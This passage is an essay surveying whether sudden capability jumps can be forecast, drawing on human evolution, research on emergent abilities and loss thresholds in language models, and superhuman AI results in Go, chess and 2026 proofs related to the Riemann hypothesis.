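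A commenter on Ngo's post gives the example of a physicist who spends years learning mathematics for physics, then takes up abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast. A graph of only their skill at algebra would show a jump, even though their mathematical ability had been growing all along.

Ngo isn't convinced, and asks why no other animal has anything like our culture, even though parrots can form words. He puts the chance of Christiano's explanation, that evolution didn't select for cultural skills directly, at 45%. He gives a 40% chance that these skills aren't much use until an animal's other abilities are nearly human, and a 15% chance that they are too complex for other animals to acquire, though he calls these numbers very rough. If cultural skills aren't useful until other abilities are in place, the jump came from the nature of intelligence rather than from evolution's lack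 of foresight, and careful developers might run into something similar. Developers can also overlook simple improvements for years, as AI researchers did when many of them dismissed neural networks.

In a debate with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky replies that brains selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough to design nuclear plants. He concludes that some small changes to a chimpanzee-like mind must make it vastly more general, whether or not anyone is aiming for generality. This is good evidence that such changes exist, but it doesn't show whether developers who are aiming for generality would find many smaller steps on the way, as Christiano expects.

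*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that the human jump came partly from culture. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. Once people could pass their knowledge on, it accumulated across generations. AI training doesn't start from nothing as each animal did, so it lacks this source of improvement. However, a model that forgets what it worked out in each conversation still loses knowledge, so a good long-term memory might bring a smaller gain of the same kind.

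In Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), another recorded debate, Ngo also argues that our ancestors' progress was abrupt because they had no other intelligent species to teach them culture. AIs have humans to teach them, and humans can do whatever an AI can't. For example, an AI that writes good code but plans badly is already useful if an engineer does the planning.

Yudkowsky partly agrees, and thinks this is one reason AI might not have much economic impact until it no longer needs people. But he thinks we should expect some "weird thresholds" in AI's development too, and that it is a mistake to treat the one in human history as unique. In his view, we imagine AI's story will be simpler only because we don't know it yet.

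Ngo's argument works best for AIs up to the human level. If an AI lacks an ability that humans also lack, humans can't make up for it. Weaker AIs might, but only if they have that ability.

### Five changes in how brains handle information

One case is a poor basis for a forecast, so it helps to look further back in evolution. In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) identify five major transitions in the history of animal minds, each defined by a change in how information flows through the nervous system rather than by a new ability.

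| Type of nervous system | Example | How information flows | What could then evolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Hydra, jellyfish | Locally, with no brain | Simple learning, such as getting used to a harmless touch |
| Centralised | Flatworms | Forward through a brain that directs the body | Combining information from several senses |
| Recurrent | Insects | Also back from later stages to earlier ones | Working memory, selective attention |
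| Laminated | Birds, mammals | Through many interacting loops at once | Predictions over different timescales |
| Reflective | Humans | Along routes that the brain can represent and change | Efficient use of symbolic language |

Barron and colleagues think each change probably began as a way to save resources. Loops let a network send a signal through the same cells again instead of using more cells for each extra step of processing, so it can do the same job with less energy. A signal that keeps circulating also stays available after its cause has gone, so an insect can learn that one event follows another. Natural selection did not favour the loops for this later benefit. The explanation is necessarily speculative, as Barron and colleagues say, because brains don't fossilise.

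Each step in the table gives the brain more control over its own processing. The obvious next step is a mind that can redesign its own processing completely. Yudkowsky names almost exactly this as a future threshold, imagining a mind that rewrites its source code to give itself new concepts for each problem it meets. However, the ability to change one's own code can't be enough for general intelligence. Barron and colleagues point out that ordinary computers can already run self-modifying programs, and those programs are not generally intelligent.

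Barron and colleagues call the transitions in the table "cumulative but not progressive". Each one builds on earlier ones, but a nematode worm can survive damage that would cripple a more complex animal, and most lineages never made the later transitions.

Other lists suggest a different next step. Antikythera starts from eight major transitions that the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry identified in the history of life, such as the origin of complex cells and of insect colonies. In these transitions, separate units typically join into a larger whole and divide up the work. The eighth is human society with language, and Antikythera extends the list with farming, cities, industry and now AI. We can't tell from the past which list to extend. Someone extending Antikythera's list would look for a new kind of partnership between people and machines, while someone extending Barron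 and colleagues' would look for a new design for a single mind.

### Could an observer have predicted the next stage?

Imagine an observer who has watched life on Earth from the beginning. They have our intelligence and science, but at each stage they know only what has happened so far.

After two or three transitions, the observer could reasonably have expected another one somewhere, eventually. They would also have seen similar minds evolve more than once. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* notes that elephants, whales and some birds independently evolved abilities much like those of apes, with very different brains. But human-level intelligence evolved only once, so the observer would have had no such evidence for that step. They would also usually have been wrong if they had predicted a transition in any particular lineage. Jellyfish, for example, have done well without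 brains for over 500 million years.

They would have done much worse at predicting the timing. Five transitions in a little over half a billion years is about one every hundred million years, but the change from ape-like ancestors to us took only about five million. By the time of *Homo erectus*, extrapolating the number of neurons could have given a decent forecast of later brain sizes, but not of what those brains would do. The number later levelled off while people invented farming, writing and science, so anyone who tracked only neurons would have concluded that the major changes were over. If the cultural explanation is right, the observer should have tracked how accurately people copied skills from one another. Unlike Fermi, they would have had to guess which quantity to measure.

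Tests of ability could have misled an observer about what kind of transition to expect. Barron and colleagues think that a lineage may have gained no new abilities when its nervous system changed. An observer who examined the wiring would have done better, since anyone who understands computing can work out that loops make memory possible. *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture* similarly proposes using the wiring of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory to anticipate what the tissue might be capable of. But examining wiring only works once the new wiring exists.

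Culture would have been even harder to foresee. Ngo suspects that if we had never seen an example of cultural learning, we would not have predicted that it could hugely benefit chimpanzees.

The test is also easier than the one we face, because the observer is as intelligent as the most intelligent creatures they have to predict, while we would have to predict minds more intelligent than our own. Yudkowsky says that chimpanzees can't represent even the number thirty-seven. An observer with a chimpanzee's mind might have noticed that some apes' heads were getting bigger, but could not have predicted that their descendants would invent algebra.

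## Whether sudden gains in AI models could be predicted

Human-level intelligence evolved only once, but developers have trained thousands of AI models, and researchers have watched many abilities appear in them. Most are abilities people already have, so they can't show what lies beyond the human level. But we can use them to test, many times over, the simpler question of whether anyone could have predicted an ability that seemed to appear suddenly.

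### The claims of 2022

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that specific abilities can appear abruptly even while a language model's loss falls smoothly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The rate was 8% for a version with 13 billion parameters and 80% for one with 175 billion. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season.

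Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called such abilities emergent and concluded that nobody could predict them just by extrapolating from smaller models. Some of their examples, with the scale at which each ability first appeared:

| Ability | Model | Parameters (billions) | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 | 2.3 × 10^22 |
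| Solving maths word problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU test) | GPT-3 | 175 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The last ability shows that experts can misjudge what more scale will do. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing on this test. Its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested a different design. Google's PaLM then did better than guessing with much the same design as GPT-3 and about eight times the computing power.

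Wei and colleagues warned that these scales are not fixed, since an ability can appear in a smaller model if its training data is better. In one case, researchers found that training models to follow instructions helped only very large ones, but another team soon got it to work in smaller models of a different type.

### A task with fifty steps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the models. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a model fails if it gets any step wrong. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^50.

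| Chance of getting a step right | Average number of correct steps out of 50 | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Chance of finishing 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 0.5% | 1 in 10^23 |
| 95% | 47.5 | 8% | 1 in 10^11 |
| 99% | 49.5 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 49.95 | 95% | 61% |

Between the first row and the third, the model gets four or five more steps right, but its chance of getting all 50 right rises more than a hundredfold. The same improvement would look steady to someone counting correct steps, but like the sudden appearance of a new ability to someone counting finished tasks.

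The GPT-3 results fit this pattern fairly well. If a sum has three digits and each is equally hard, success rates of 1%, 8% and 80% mean the models got a single digit right about 22%, 43% and 93% of the time. That is fast progress, but the largest model had 13 times as many parameters as the one before it.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models with two kinds of arithmetic problem. When they kept the models' answers but changed the scoring from all-or-nothing to the number of wrong digits, the jump in performance became a smooth curve. When they returned to all-or-nothing scoring with many more questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance. A short test can easily miss such low success rates, because a model with a 0.5% chance of finishing a task has about a 60% chance of failing 100 times in a row.

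Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed to find there appeared under just two scoring rules. One rule requires an exact match with the right answer. The other applies to multiple-choice questions and gives full marks if the model rates the right option as the most likely, and nothing otherwise. Under this second rule, a model could raise its probability for the right option from 10% to 30% and gain nothing if it still gave a wrong option 35%. They also created "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule. They knew of no earlier reports of sudden jumps in such networks.

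### Whether the jump is an illusion

Even if the scoring explains the jump, the jump may matter more than the gradual improvement behind it. Suppose the 50 steps are those needed to break into a bank's network. An attacker who gets 45 of them right may gain nothing, and the bank has little reason to care that the attacker's skill improved smoothly. The success rate at each step is mainly useful for forecasting.

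Whether a jump like this is also a qualitative transition depends on whether the weaker model could make up for its mistakes by trying again. A model that gets 90% of steps right would need about 200 attempts, on average, to finish the 50-step task, which is practical if there is a way to tell when an attempt has succeeded. On the 500-step task it would need about 10^23 attempts, too many to be feasible even with far more time and many more copies of the model. A model that gets 99% of steps right would need only about 150. The same small improvement is therefore only a threshold effect on the short task but a qualitative transition on the long one.

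However, if the weaker model could check each step and redo the ones it got wrong, it would finish the 500-step task in about 556 attempted steps. A model that learned to detect its own mistakes might therefore seem to improve at every long task at once.

A forecaster who knows the success rate at each step can predict the jump. If the error rate starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 0.5% to 8%, then 28%, then 53%. Fermi used a similar method when he plotted a quantity that moved gradually towards a known critical value. But real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, a limitation that Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in their own model. If a model can't do one of the steps at all, it will never finish the task, however good it gets at the others.

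Scoring doesn't explain every jump either. Wei and colleagues had already checked six BIG-Bench tasks and found that larger models assigned more probability to the right answers even while accuracy stayed flat. That supports Schaeffer's explanation, but it didn't show at what size accuracy would start to rise. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that the jumps on two multiple-choice tests, one of them MMLU, remained when models were scored by the probability they assigned to the right answer. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think Schaeffer's team had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. The team itself said that some of the claimed abilities appear to be mirages, but it didn't claim that language models can't have emergent abilities.

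In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object to how both sides use the word "emergence". In physics, a property is emergent if it allows a much shorter description of a system, whether or not it appears abruptly. For example, engineers can predict how water will flow through a pipe from its pressure and volume, without following each molecule. By this standard, a language model shows emergence if it forms new internal concepts that make problems simpler. A jump in its test scores is neither necessary nor sufficient, since a calculator does arithmetic far better than people without forming any concepts. This standard is closer to what a transition beyond human thought would involve, but it is much harder to measure than a test score.

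### How an ability can arrive all at once

Some abilities arrive abruptly under any scoring rule. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains one way this happens. When a language model predicts the next word, parts of it called *attention heads* determine which earlier words it draws on. At first a head spreads its attention almost evenly over all of them, but to be useful it often has to concentrate on a few particular words.

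Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia, a set of public models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each that differed only in their random starting values. In one task, a model had to continue a sequence of numbers that it had already seen once. The probability it gave to the right number stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so the scoring can't have caused the jump.

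To find out what had changed, the researchers took the attention patterns from just after the jump and inserted them into the copy of the model from just before it. Changing only the 16 heads that mattered most recovered most of the gain. Some of these heads had learned to look at the previous word, and others had learned to find something to copy. The task needed both kinds of head, so a model with only one kind still did badly.

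A simpler experiment shows why a model may make no partial progress. Baherwani and colleagues gave small models a random string of 16 bits (zeros and ones), followed by 16 more that depended on the first string. Each new bit was 1 if an odd number of three particular earlier bits were 1, and 0 otherwise. For each new bit, the model had to discover the right three out of 560 possible combinations. The task itself is all-or-nothing, not just the scoring, because knowing two of the three bits doesn't help predict the new one. The third is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and it reverses the answer if it is 1.

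The models' loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply each time they learned one of the new bits. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right bits, the models learned the whole task almost at once. With strings of 32 bits, the models could still learn rules that used very few or nearly all of the earlier bits, but not rules that used a moderate number. One likely reason is that there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 bits out of 32, but only 32 ways to choose one and one way to choose all of them.

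The computer scientist Eric Michaud and his colleagues have suggested that language consists of a huge number of small skills, each of which a model either has or lacks. This could explain how sudden gains fit with smooth overall progress. If a model learns thousands of these skills at different times, its average loss falls smoothly even though it gains each one suddenly.

The timing was also partly luck. Some of the smaller Pythia models never learned to continue the sequence, while others of the same size did. All the models with 160 million or more parameters learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing still varied widely between runs of the same size. With ten runs, a researcher can estimate the odds that a model of a given size will have an ability by a given point. A company that trains its largest model only once may know these odds but still be unable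 to predict whether that model will have the ability by then.

### Forecasting from weaker models

Emergent abilities can look more sudden than they are because researchers have so few models to compare. With only five models, each several times larger than the last, a smooth curve can look like a step. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used 77 public models from 21 families to address this.

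They began with the models' scores on standard tests of things like general knowledge, school mathematics and programming. These scores rose and fell together so closely that three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation. The first of the three, a sort of general ability, captured nearly 80% alone. Ruan and colleagues then assumed that

success rate on a new task = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

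where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three numbers, the βs are how much each number matters for the task, α reflects how easy the task is, and σ is an S-shaped function like the one that joins many tests into one scale.

They fitted this formula to the 47 weaker models and used it to predict how the other 30 would do on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: subtracting three-digit numbers, multiplying two-digit numbers, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The predictions were accurate, and much better than those based on computing power alone. Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024, before the next generation of models was released. By September they could check the formulas against 20 new models, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and the predictions held up well.

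This is strong evidence that some abilities that looked unpredictable in 2022 were predictable. But the method works best when a few of the weaker models already do slightly better than chance. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) objects that forecasters who fit S-shaped curves usually include models already past the threshold, so they aren't really predicting emergence. It suggests looking at easy and hard questions separately. On some multiple-choice tests, larger models do better on one kind but worse on the other, so the average barely changes. A forecaster who separates them may see a change coming before the average rises.

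Snell and colleagues set themselves a harder problem, in which every available model is still guessing. They solved it by *finetuning* weak models, which means giving them some extra training on examples of the task. A finetuned model starts to succeed at a weaker overall level than it otherwise would, and the more examples it gets, the earlier it succeeds. Snell and colleagues finetuned models on different numbers of examples and fitted the formula

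E = k × (log D)^α + C

where E is the loss at which the ability appears, D is the number of examples, and k, α and C are constants. They then worked backwards to the handful of examples that a person might include in an ordinary prompt.

On all four of their tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. In some cases, the researchers could make the prediction using only models with a quarter of the computing power of the first model that succeeded. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a fourfold gap would give about ten months' warning. However, stronger models had already passed these tests, so the researchers knew there was a threshold to find.

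Snell and colleagues measured progress by loss and not by size, because models of different sizes tend to have similar abilities when their loss is the same. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) turns this into a definition: an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. On some tasks, models do no better than guessing until their loss falls below a threshold, η, whatever their size and whatever the scoring rule. Suppose the loss of a model with N parameters is L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is a floor that no model can get below and N₀ and α are constants. The ability then appears when

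N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

This formula is very sensitive to errors. If α is 0.1 and a forecaster overestimates the distance between the threshold and the floor by about 11%, the model will have to be 2.9 times as large as predicted.

Later experiments support the idea of a threshold but also show that it is hard to guess where one will fall. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes small models that had to recall number sequences from earlier in their input. They learned to continue a recalled sequence when their loss fell to slightly over 0.1, but learned to resume it, by getting the first number right, only at about 0.065. These thresholds were nearly the same across almost all model sizes. But nobody could have predicted from the loss alone that two such similar abilities would appear separately, or in that order.

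Loss thresholds have also become less useful since 2024, because loss misses the progress that comes from reinforcement learning.

### Warning signs during training

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when, in a single training run, a model would develop *induction*, the ability to reuse a pattern from earlier in a text. If an article has mentioned Ada Lovelace and the word "Ada" comes up again, the model predicts "Lovelace". Researchers already knew that induction takes two attention heads. One records which word came before each word, and another in a later layer uses that information to find the word to copy. The first head forms earlier in training, so it can serve as a warning that induction may follow.

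Howe trained 30 very small models that differed only in their random starting values. The order in which the models formed the first part almost perfectly predicted the order in which they developed induction (correlation 0.977). The warning typically came 975 steps ahead, or about 15% of the training run. Training loss predicted the order equally well, but only 50 steps ahead, when the jump was practically under way.

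Across 80 runs, the warning came about 84% of the way to the step where the ability appeared. A warning at step 5,000 therefore predicts the ability at around step 5,950, and Howe's margin of error runs from 5,550 to 6,800. Howe set this rule before testing it on five new runs with a setting that none of the earlier runs had used. The ability appeared within the margin in all five.

The method also produced false alarms. Howe designed an artificial language in which keeping track of the previous word was useful even without induction, then trained ten models that couldn't learn induction. The warning sign appeared in all ten. Howe removed the false alarms by also requiring an early improvement in the models' behaviour, but this fix depended on knowing what the warning sign was for and what else might cause it.

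Howe limits the result to small models and to named abilities with known warning signs. Nobody knows of such a sign for most of the abilities that worry people. AI companies also train each of their largest models only once, so they have no failed runs on which to measure false alarms.

### What forecasters still disagree about

Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable sudden gains are, and can't yet tell whether the new methods will make them easier to forecast. In one of their examples, models became much better at adding large numbers when people told them to work step by step, even though the models hadn't changed. To predict that jump, a forecaster would have had to guess when somebody would think of the right instruction, which can't be inferred from model size or loss.

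Experts can badly misjudge when AI will reach a given score, even on a clearly defined test. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which experts gave AI a 50% chance of scoring 55% by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that models reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026.

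Scores jumped even more on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of unfamiliar game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

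The 30-point difference between Astra's two scores came from the setup, not the model, so part of the jump resembles what happened when people told models to do addition step by step. But 70% is still an enormous gain in eight months.

A score of under 1% was very little help in judging how close the models were to doing well on the test. They might have been missing many skills or only one, just as a model might fail a 50-step task because it can't do any of the steps or because it can't do one of them. The low scores were also partly deliberate, since people who design a test like this look for things that current models can't do. Scores on new tests will therefore tend to start near zero and, if models are improving quickly, to rise quickly.

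Scores on the previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, might have given a forecaster a rough idea of how quickly models would improve on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. Someone who had seen most of that rise could reasonably have guessed that models would take a year or two to solve ARC-AGI-3. They would have been right that models would solve it, but their date would have been somewhat late. They would not have needed to guess what kind of ability to expect, because the test had already defined it.

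### Abilities that nobody has named

Every successful forecast so far has been about an ability that people could already describe and test. Ruan and colleagues needed a test that some models had taken, Snell and colleagues needed examples with the right answers, and Howe needed to know which part of the model to watch. It is hard to see how any of these methods could predict an ability that nobody had named.

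Howe also tried looking for general signs of reorganisation inside the network, without telling the program which ability to expect. Some of the experiments involved *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. At first the method seemed to work very well, giving a warning 34,200 steps ahead. In a second round of tests, however, it raised false alarms on networks that never learned the task. It had mostly been detecting changes the experimenter had made to the training rather than the approach of a new ability.

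One failure doesn't show that the idea is hopeless. Krakauer and colleagues describe unpublished work by Guth and Ménard, who found that the way an image-processing network stores information can change qualitatively when the network reaches a particular size. With a reliable sign of such changes, developers might learn that something new is forming, and perhaps when, but they would still have to find out what it was.

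Developers often don't know everything their existing models can do. Ganguli and colleagues argue that whole areas of competence can stay unknown until somebody happens to give a model the right input. They tried using ordinary language models to recommend products, which nobody had built them to do, and were surprised that larger models could do it reasonably well. Wei and colleagues also thought we probably don't know the full range of tasks language models can perform.

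The record of past predictions looks better than it should, because researchers can only add an ability to a list of emergent abilities once somebody has noticed it and written a test for it. An ability that nobody has thought to look for doesn't count as a missed prediction, so we can't use these lists to work out what share of new abilities anyone foresaw.

Many unnamed abilities may be combinations of familiar skills that nobody has tried. If a model has 1,000 skills, there are 499,500 ways to pair them and about 166 million ways to combine three. No one could test them all, but a person could understand any one of them after seeing it. Researchers might also be able to predict it with existing methods, once somebody had named it and designed a test for it.

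An ability that depends on concepts we don't have would be much harder to predict. A forecaster couldn't identify it by combining known skills, and might not be able to write a test for it or recognise a correct answer.

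## What AI systems that surpass humans have shown so far

An ability that depends on concepts we lack would be hard to forecast, but systems that already outperform people might show signs of it. The obvious places to look are board games, where programs passed the best players years ago, and mathematics, where AI models solved several famous problems in 2026.

Margaret Boden's distinction between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing framework and transforming that framework gives a rough measure of how new an idea is. Less capable minds can sometimes understand even a transformative idea, since students now learn the theory with which Einstein transformed physics. So it matters both how new an AI's idea is and whether people can follow it once they have seen it.

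### Move 37 and the strength of game programs

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals almost never played so early. AlphaGo's model of human play estimated the chance of a human making that move at about one in 10,000. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game and went on to win the match four games to one.

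Move 37 surprised Go players, but it explored ideas they already understood, because they had always weighed territory near the edge against influence over the centre. People could also learn from such moves. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, and found that they made better decisions and tried new moves more often after superhuman programs arrived.

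AlphaGo first learned from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, so the abstraction barrier does not apply to it. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries, then replaced some with its own. It understood ladders, a simple chase across the board that beginners learn early, only late in its training, so anyone judging its progress by the human order of learning would have underestimated it.

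*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how the strength of game-playing programs grows with computing power in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 rating points, enough to win about 95% of games against the earlier version, until play was nearly perfect and the curve levelled off. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so Jones could forecast results on larger boards from smaller ones. The curves show no special change at the level of the best human players, wherever that level falls.

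Jones also found that a program with less training could play as well if it thought longer about each move. A program with a tenth of the training needed about 15 times as much thinking. By this measure superhuman play is a difference of degree, because a weaker program can reach the same strength given enough time. But if the same ratio held over a millionfold gap in training, the weaker program would have to think 15^6, or about 11 million, times as long. It would need more than four months for a move that took the other program one second. In practice, that would be a qualitative change, even though the curve has no break.

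### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, for concepts that human players didn't have. AlphaZero's neural network represents a chess position as a list of numbers, and they treated a concept as a direction in the space of such lists. To find concepts, they looked for directions that separated the lines of play AlphaZero chose from worse lines from its search.

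Researchers extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and kept only those that passed two tests. First, a weaker version of AlphaZero had to choose better moves in new positions after training on examples of the concept. Second, the concept had to be more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games. Four leading grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four did better on new puzzles.

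The AlphaZero study is the most direct evidence so far that people can learn some of a superhuman system's unfamiliar concepts. But it had only four players and no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the players' improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles. The first test also removed any concept that a weaker program couldn't learn, so the study doesn't show whether people can learn the others.

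### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann connected the prime numbers with the zeros of a certain function, the inputs at which it equals 0. He conjectured that all of these zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a version that doesn't mention zeros. If each whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, independently of the others, we could calculate the expected number of primes up to n. The hypothesis implies that the true number differs from this expected number by little more than √n.

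In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof shows that no nontrivial zero of the zeta function is more than 3/8 away from the critical line, which limits the error in estimating the number of primes below n to about n^(7/8). There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24. Ignoring smaller factors, the new result limits the error in estimating that count to about 10^21, while the full hypothesis would limit it to about 10^12.

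Mathematicians had long expected that proving even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis would require new concepts. The AI's proof used none, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The number theorist Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", some of which came from Dunn and his colleague Maksym Radziwiłł. Both have been working with other experts to understand the proof, and they have made progress. The proof is an example of combinational creativity that people can follow. It also shows that experts can be wrong about which problems require new concepts, so solving a famous problem is not in itself a sign of a new kind of thought.

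Anthropic had similarly described a more limited result, which its model Claude found in August, as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. On 20 November, Anthropic's mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step.

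*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps:

1. Certain weighted sums over the primes up to x never rise much above √x anywhere in a range from Y to Y^(3/2), such as from 10,000 to a million. There are such ranges however far out one looks.
2. A zero to the right of the critical line would eventually push these sums above that limit, so there is no such zero.
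3. The zeros are arranged symmetrically around the line, so there are none to the left either.

The second and third steps use well-understood methods. The difficult step is the first, which uses chains of *theta lifts*, an established way to turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. In an announcement quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who had dealt with a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov's method relies on functions that equal zero several times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this. Claude proposed to imitate it with a chain of about √X theta lifts for a sum of length X, so a sum over the numbers up to a million takes about a thousand lifts.

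The announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses old ingredients, but the idea of chaining so many of them together may be new. It could be transformative if other mathematicians find the chain useful elsewhere, but few can judge that yet. An expert told Quanta Magazine's weekly blog, *Transformation*, that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean proof made it worth taking seriously. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) went further, denying that any human could reasonably claim to understand the proof.

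*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) shows how much work is left. Two days after the announcement, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein had a 265-page draft, written with the help of three AI systems and meant to explain the proof in classical terms. The draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but does not fully prove any of them.

So the proof is correct, but people don't yet understand it, though they may with time. Specialists often need months to absorb a long proof by another person, and Aaronson expects that mathematicians will take years to reconstruct these ideas for themselves. Quanta Magazine notes that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of its human guide. Alpöge steered Claude to the right analogy before it overtook him, so at least one person could follow the reasoning a long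 way.

The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. The comparison is apt in a way he may not have intended, because move 37 looked alien at first, but professional Go players could later study and use it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that before the proof, people had named this problem more often than any other as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. That makes it hard to argue that AI merely solved whichever famous problems happened to suit it. But hardly anyone predicted the date correctly. A week before the announcement, the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was that the problem would be solved in about 2035, and in July it had been the 2040s. Mowshowitz thinks the real expectation was somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026, because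 many forecasters don't keep their predictions up to date.

### Going further down known paths

OpenAI's disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 is harder to classify. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A 10-by-10 grid with one-unit spacing has 180 such pairs. Erdős thought that, for large n, no arrangement could do much better than a carefully scaled grid. An AI model used a high-dimensional shape to find a counterexample.

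Few mathematicians had looked for one. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, those who did were unlikely to persist with such a tedious construction without some hint that it would work. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman said that AIs can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than people can without getting overwhelmed. He was describing an advantage in stamina, which is closer to what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence than to quality superintelligence.

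Mathematicians also disagree about how much credit the model's ideas deserve. Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine, says that the model relied on some very difficult human mathematics, but that no human should get credit for the solution itself. Sendhil Mullainathan saw small new abstractions in it. If he is right, the result goes slightly beyond exploration, but people still understood it quickly enough to debate its ideas.

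The search for elliptic curves of high rank is a much clearer case. An elliptic curve has an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and mathematicians want to find its rational points, where x and y are both whole numbers or fractions. This curve passes through (3, 5), since 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent line at that point crosses the curve again at (129/100, 383/1000), another rational point. Drawing more lines leads from the first point to every other rational point on the curve, so its rank is 1. A curve of rank 2 requires two independent starting points. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

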